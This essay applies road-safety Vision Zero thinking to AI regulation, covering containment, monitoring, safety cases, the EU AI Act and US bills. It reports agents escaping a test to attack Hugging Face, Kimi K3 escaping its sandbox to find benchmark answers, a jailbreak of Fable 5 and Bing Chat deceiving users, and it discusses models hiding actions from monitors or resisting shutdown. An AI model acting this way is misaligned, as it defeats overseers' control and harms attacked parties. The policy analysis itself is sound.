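Suppose that 1,200 agents, the number in the Hugging Face case, each take one action every ten seconds. If the system decides on the halt automatically, the total is:

1,200 × 0.1 × 35 = 4,200 actions

If the decision instead takes an hour, the most that OpenAI's targets allow for notifying staff and checking a serious alert, the total is about a hundred times higher:

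1,200 × 0.1 × 3,635 ≈ 436,000 actions

Neither number includes the time it takes to notice the problem, so a fast switch helps mainly when nobody has to debate whether to use it.

The formula leaves out how much damage each action does, which depends on what the system can reach. A single message can reveal a secret. Stealing a large file takes longer, and a limit on outgoing data can slow it further. If downloading a model's weights at an ordinary speed takes an hour, a thief would have about 1 percent of them after 35 seconds. Over a connection a hundred times faster, the thief would have nearly all of them in that time, so the speed of the connection would matter more than the speed of the switch.

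These limits are strictest while a model is least useful, and a company removes much of the containment in order to sell the model. A cable barrier, by contrast, stays in place for as long as people use the road. OpenAI's employees can use a model with access to the internet and company systems once it has passed tests of its behaviour and of the monitors, and customers connect models to their own email and files.

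OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes some ways to limit the damage a failing agent can do in a product made of always-on agents. Each agent has its own computer, users set rules for what it may do, and a separate check runs before it acts. Separate computers should keep one agent's mistake from spreading directly to the others, but they don't help if the same fault in the underlying model affects every agent at once.

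The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers. A competitor that skips monitoring saves that money, which is one argument for making monitoring compulsory.

### Removing a dangerous ability

A developer can also make the model itself less dangerous. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

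| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. It also cancelled only about a sixth of the increase since the previous version:

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

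The released model is therefore less dangerous than it might have been but far more dangerous than the one it replaces. Moonshot says the model still lags behind the best closed models, and that the company made the cuts to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By that standard the cuts worked, because a rival open model already scored higher.

Filtering harmful material out of the training data is closer to the Safe System approach than teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. Refusal depends on the model recognising such a request, and in the MIT experiment with Meta's model, researchers removed that protection for about $200. Restoring missing knowledge is probably harder, because someone has to find the material and train the model on it. But a model that is very good at ordinary programming can work out much about attacking software without that material, which may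 be why the score fell so little.

### Who has to put the limits in place

A policy brief by the European think tank interface proposes shifting liability for AI agents in the way Britain's Automated Vehicles Act shifts it for self-driving cars. Under the Act, liability moves from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car drives itself to a certain degree. The brief proposes that responsibility for an AI agent should likewise move to the developer and others further up the supply chain, because users can prevent less as the agent decides more for itself.

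Holding designers liable comes close to the Vision Zero rule that they must act when users fail. But liability decides who pays after an injury, whereas Vision Zero also expects designers to change the system. For AI, each company's duties would also have to match what it controls. The developer can limit what a model learns, the hosting company can limit how many copies run, and the deploying business can decide which files and accounts the model may use.

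OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a similar division of work, asking governments to require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Expecting a business to protect its own passwords is reasonable, but Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's decision to run a dangerous test. And if every party has a duty, each can blame another for a failure. Vision Zero guards against this by making designers ultimately responsible, and an AI law would need a similar rule for cases where several parties could have prevented the harm.

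### Measuring control before anyone is hurt

Swedish officials track speeding and seat belt use because both change before the number of deaths does. An AI developer could likewise track measures that can get worse without anyone being hurt: how often monitors catch misbehaviour that staff have planted, how much of its models' activity the monitors cover, how long it takes to halt a model after the first warning sign, and how often models get through a barrier in tests.

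OpenAI already collects some of the evidence by having teams of its own models try to escape or reach the internet. If 300 such attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below about 1 percent, by the same calculation as for years without a catastrophe. That sounds reassuring, but a real system may get many more chances. If it makes 100 separate attempts and each has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

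1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

The result also applies only to attackers as capable as the models in the test. A developer would have to repeat the test with every stronger model, much as carmakers repeat crash tests for every new design.

Road researchers are also trying to learn from simulated accidents. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) proposes building a detailed digital copy of a road system, using AI to invent rare situations, and changing them slightly to see which versions end in a crash. It warns that simulating individual drivers accurately doesn't guarantee safer roads overall. Tests of AI barriers have the same weakness, because the combination can fail even if every part passes.

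### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers can plot a pedestrian's risk of death against a car's speed because they have records of people hit at many speeds. No such curve exists for the harm an AI system could do to a society, and nobody knows what quantity should replace speed. OpenAI has called for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, but according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify an exact threshold.

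Not knowing the threshold also makes cooperation harder. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players had to pay jointly to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know the threshold, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Sweden's 1999 speed limits were also rough judgments, so a society can start without a precise curve. But road engineers could correct their numbers using data from crashes that killed a few people at a time, and nobody can safely collect such data on catastrophes.

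The human body tolerates about as much force today as it did in 1997, so a barrier built then still works. AI capability changes from one version to the next, as Moonshot's scores show, so a safeguard that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that safety arguments for AI are harder to make rigorous than those for aviation or nuclear power, partly because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

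Most drivers are trying not to crash. A criminal who uses AI is trying to cause harm and will look for the weakest target. If Moonshot's scores carried over to real attacks, someone with three unrelated flaws to exploit would succeed with at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time, with or without the cuts:

with cyberattack material: 1 − 0.095³ ≈ 99.9 percent

as released: 1 − 0.19³ ≈ 99.3 percent

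A limit that noticeably reduces accidents may therefore do little against an attacker who can keep trying.

A car also doesn't search for a gap in the barrier, whereas a capable model may. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online. This matters for how much protection several barriers give together. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three will fail only one time in a thousand. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that the model finds one weakness that defeats them all, the combined risk is about 50 times higher:

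0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1 percent

Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly change that result. Developers need barriers that fail for different reasons, such as physical disconnection from the internet and a monitor that runs on separate computers. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

Most of these limits stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. Moonshot cannot stop, monitor or count downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the only remaining limits are those in the model itself and in the world around it.

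### Layers and preparation outside the laboratory

Imperfect limits can still reduce harm, especially if they work at different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists four layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous actions, and monitoring what gets through. The Safe System similarly combines lower speeds, barriers, air bags and ambulances. All of these fail sometimes, but each reduces the harm that the others don't prevent.

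The measures outside the laboratory matter most against misuse and published weights, because they don't depend on controlling the model. OpenAI argues that there is now a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help people fix software faster than criminals can attack it. Suppose that defenders repaired half of the flaws that a model like Moonshot's could exploit. Even if the model stayed at its full strength, its success rate over all the original flaws would fall by half:

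0.5 × 90.5 ≈ 45 percent

Removing the training material lowered the rate only to 81 percent. The repairs would also protect people against every other model, including those whose developers had removed none of that material. But the repairs are harder than the calculation suggests, because attackers can concentrate on the flaws that remain and many organisations are slow to update old software.

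Other industries also prepare for prevention to fail. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* describes American agencies that bring together the operators of each kind of critical infrastructure, and an international scale for nuclear incidents. The shared scale lets countries understand a report without arguing over its terms during an emergency. The paper argues that the AI field has to build such arrangements before its first disaster, whereas other fields built theirs from decades of experience. A common scale would be hard to design for AI because a single failure can begin as a software problem and end in a biology laboratory.

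Preparation of this kind helps with harms that a society can survive, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or a fast-spreading fraud. It helps much less with a permanent loss of control, because there might be nobody left with the power to carry out the plan. The same paper accepts that prevention is still the best investment against extinction. For those harms, developers would have to rely mainly on the limits inside the laboratory, and would need good evidence that the limits work before training a model strong enough to seriously test them.

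## Requiring evidence of safety before an AI system is released

A rule can require a developer to produce evidence of safety before it trains a model, uses it internally or sells it. The rule needs a threshold for which models it covers, a test or safety case, a reviewer, and somebody with the power to delay or block the model. A weakness in one part can undermine the rest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed framework, points out that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so CAISI's staffing would limit how well the requirement worked.

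Lawmakers usually set the threshold by the amount of computing used in training, because a developer can estimate that before training begins, while nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The main American bill sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. That would take 30,000 chips about three months if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second.

Computing power is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to achieve the same abilities with less of it. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a dangerous model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after. It would eventually fall below a fixed computing threshold without becoming any safer. A threshold based on ability avoids this problem, but it depends on tests, which may be unreliable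 if a model can detect that it is being tested.

### A safety case from claim to doubt

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of railways, oil rigs and nuclear plants have long had to write them. An invented example shows how one might work for AI.

The developer claims that selling a model through its own website will not noticeably help a novice make a biological weapon. It supports this with three narrower claims: the model adds little to what novices can already do, a filter blocks dangerous requests, and staff close the accounts of people who keep trying.

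For evidence on the first of these, the developer gives 100 novices a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty and lets half of them use the model. Six of the 50 with the model succeed, compared with four of the 50 without it.

difference: 12% − 8% = 4 percentage points

margin of error: 2 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 50 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 50) ≈ 12 percentage points

The model may have made no difference, or it may have raised the success rate by 16 points, from 8 to 24 percent. A regulator who had to prove danger could not act on this result. When the developer has to show safety, the result is not enough for approval either, because the trial is too small to rule out the increase. Halving the margin of error would take about 400 people.

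The case then rests mostly on the filter. Testers find that it stops 99 percent of dangerous requests, and staff close the account after one in five of those it stops. Each request therefore has a 1 percent chance of getting an answer and a 19.8 percent chance of ending the account. The chance of getting even one answer before losing the account is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.198) ≈ 5 percent

That is fairly reassuring, since making a weapon would take many answers. But someone who can open 15 accounts has about an even chance of getting at least one:

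1 − 0.952¹⁵ ≈ 52 percent

The developer now needs evidence about how well it checks customers' identities, which a plain list of test scores would not have revealed.

A bigger doubt is that the percentages assume each request has a separate chance of success, although someone could find a wording that always gets past the filter. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, and the model then identified software flaws and showed how to exploit them. Further testing makes an undiscovered trick less likely but can't rule one out. A good reviewer would therefore also ask how soon the developer would notice such a trick and whether it could still withdraw the model, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

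People who write safety cases can also fool themselves. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for so long, and had treated the work as paperwork. This is a strong reason to give the review of a safety case to someone whose job is to find out why it might be wrong.

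### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

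These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Under the Act, the Commission can enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not change the dates for the duties for general-purpose models.

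No European official has to approve a model before its release. The closest thing to a safety case is the report that developers send the Commission's AI Office under the voluntary code of practice, explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. The Act's duties mostly concern models that a company puts on the market, so it is a weaker check on models that stay inside the laboratory, where the worst incidents of 2026 began.

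### The American proposals

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law requiring evidence of safety before an AI system's release. In June, after the Amazon researchers' discovery, the Commerce Department had improvised by using export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models until the department lifted the controls later that month.

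The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and records the bill's referral to committee on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor, explains that the requirements increase with company size. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks by the time of release. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a public safety framework and a yearly independent audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess its safeguards continuously. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the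 commerce secretary.

But the developer would not have to wait for the verifier's approval. The secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. The bill therefore requires companies to produce evidence in advance but leaves the government with the burden of proving danger.

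The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two gaps that matter for the worst risks. The higher tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a company that spent $20 billion on a model but sold nothing would not need a verifier. Officials also could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

The bill has some good protections against lenient verifiers. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Some groups doubt that private verifiers should do the job at first. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, argues that government has to go first because no independent private market exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there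 are only about five frontier laboratories, few enough for government assessors to be faster and more independent. A private verifier that lost one of these customers could lose a fifth of its business, which is a good argument for starting with public assessors if Congress will pay for enough of them.

States would lose the power to add their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. An earlier draft went further in overriding state laws. The Institute for Law & AI called that draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written.

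The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. One supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, compared this ability to a car's brakes in a July article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The comparison is fair, but the ability to shut a system down, like a car's brakes, isn't enough to show a regulator that it's safe.

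Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". An incident can qualify without causing harm, for example if a model hides its actions from a monitor or resists an instruction to shut down. But the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This might exclude the Hugging Face attack, which began in a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents got out, but it would be safer to state in the bill that the exclusion ends at that point.

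Senators have discussed the strongest powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to give developers a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions, which would put more of the burden on developers than the FRONTIER Act does. But by mid-September the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

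| Law or proposal | Models or companies covered | Evidence or safeguard required | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Over 10²⁵ operations | Tests, risk assessment and risk reduction | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10²⁶ operations, more duties for larger companies | Risk report, then audits and verifiers for larger companies | Orders of 45 or 90 days for imminent catastrophic risk |
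| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Over $100 million of computing and $500 million of revenue | Ability to shut the model down | Orders after a covered incident |
| Senate draft (unpublished) | Most advanced models | Proof of reasonable precautions | Block on release |

Congress has made little progress on any of them. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. By the end of the month, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait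 until after the November election.

That election changed the prospects for legislation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. Two House Democrats and a Republican are forming a caucus on AI safety, and Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. So far these are only plans for writing laws. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins, so the sponsors of the July bills would have to reintroduce them.

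### Bills drafted before the incident

Sponsors introduced both House bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The timing makes the bills look reactive, and one FRONTIER sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the escape in a statement from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

However, the drafts predate the news. The kill switch text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. FRONTIER grew out of *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft dated 2 June, which already contained a similar definition of acceptable risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, compares the two versions and concludes that the sponsors had done seven weeks of real work on the bill and that the attack had mainly reduced the number of sceptics.

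The attack therefore affected the bills' timing and reception more than their content. A warning shot is most useful to an anticipatory regime when it works this way, because a bill drafted in the days after an accident is likely to deal only with that accident. But more than four months later, neither bill had become law.

### How much evidence should come before a rule

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter state bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He argued that an approach to AI "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position that year, asking for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy.

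*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a lack of evidence is a reason to regulate, because rules can produce the evidence. Companies hold much of the evidence and decide what to publish. In February 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes deceived and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from it. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and technology companies fund much of their work.

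The history of car safety supports this argument. NHTSA's database of every fatal crash began only in 1975, seven years after the first standards took effect. NHTSA, which the early rules had made necessary, produced much of the evidence about which standards worked.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". This comparison is weaker because researchers had linked smoking to many deaths by 1965, whereas nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. People can also ask for evidence in good faith. Casper and colleagues found that five of Bommasani's group had company ties that their article did not list. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't make the argument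 wrong.

The disagreement is fairly narrow. Casper and colleagues distinguish process rules, which govern how developers work, from substantive rules, which limit what they may do with their systems. For food, a nutrition label requirement is a process rule and an ingredient ban is a substantive one. A duty to test a model and show the results to a reviewer is a process rule, and their argument supports it well. A power to block the model is substantive and highly committal, so Bommasani's standard would apply to it. One way to satisfy both sides is to require the tests now, after agreeing which results would justify blocking a model.

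One practical objection to early rules is that lawmakers may choose the wrong hazard. Cruz said the Senate talks were about biological and nuclear threats, but the incidents of 2026 involved agents breaking into computer systems. A law that required evidence only about weapons would not have helped prevent those break-ins. Rules that require developers to look for hazards and explain what they find are less likely to fail in this way than rules that list the hazards.

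Large companies can also afford compliance more easily. If testing and audits cost $10 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it, while a company with $5 billion would spend 0.2 percent. The FRONTIER Act's tiers solve much of this problem, but they also create the gap for companies with little revenue. Big companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, complains that technology executives write the laws that regulate them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international approaches by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones resembling existing industry practice had become law. That fits Massie's complaint, but it could also mean that legislators prefer rules they already know companies can follow.

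The last objection is that delay costs lives. Suppose that a medical model would save 1,000 people a year and that a safety review takes three months, which costs about 250 lives. If a disaster would kill a million people, the review saves more lives than it costs only if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than:

250 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 4,000

Someone who thinks a review would cut the risk by 1 in 1,000 should support it, but someone who expects a cut of only 1 in 10,000 should not. Neither has data to settle the question, so people who agree about the value of evidence still disagree about the rule. A faster review would be easier for both to support, since a two-week review would have to cut the risk by only about 1 in 26,000 to justify the delay.

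### What a zero goal could mean for AI

Any rule about releasing AI has to define "safe enough". The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a cost-benefit test, and it produces the kind of trade that Vision Zero forbids. Suppose that a model is worth $20 billion to society but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected loss is:

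0.001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion

The model passes, and it would still pass at any risk below 1 in 500. If its benefits doubled, that limit would rise to 1 in 250, so the people exposed to the risk would have no fixed limit to rely on.

Zero tolerance for every AI harm would go to the other extreme. A model that answers a billion questions a day and gives dangerous medical advice once in ten million answers makes 100 such mistakes a day, and no developer could show before release that the number would be zero. Regulators would also struggle to measure progress, because many victims never learn that AI was involved, and better reporting would look like an increase in harm. Even Vision Zero tolerates minor injuries. For everyday AI harms, zero doesn't work as a condition of release, but it makes sense as a long-term goal for the gravest injuries, with developers expected to fix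 each cause they find.

Zero tolerance for catastrophes is easier to defend than zero tolerance for all harm, because a society can't learn from a loss it doesn't survive. But yearly counts reveal little about the risk of rare disasters, since the count stays at zero until the first one happens. An agency with this goal would have to judge the safeguards instead, for example by how often test models escape their isolation. It would also have to decide how much doubt to tolerate. If it insisted on zero risk, it would have to ban frontier models, because nobody can prove that a catastrophe is impossible.

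A numerical ceiling says how much doubt is allowed. Suppose that the ceiling is a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per model per year. A developer estimates a 10 percent chance that its model will try to escape, a 1 percent chance that the barriers will fail if it does, and a 10 percent chance that nobody will then be able to stop it:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

The model just meets the limit. But if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true risk could be 27 times higher or lower, from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 270,000. With that much uncertainty, the model could be released if the regulator had to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer had to prove it safe.

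The ceiling also has to take account of the number of models. If five laboratories each release four models a year, and each model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is about 2 percent for one year's models and 18 percent for those of a decade:

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2 percent

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent

To keep the total risk from each year's 20 models below 1 in 10,000, a regulator would have to hold each model to about 1 in 200,000. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 600,000 realistic trials without a failure for every new model. Most of the confidence would therefore have to come from understanding how a model could fail and what would prevent those failures, as in a safety case. A regulator could still start with a looser ceiling and lower it as the methods improve, with zero as the long-term goal.
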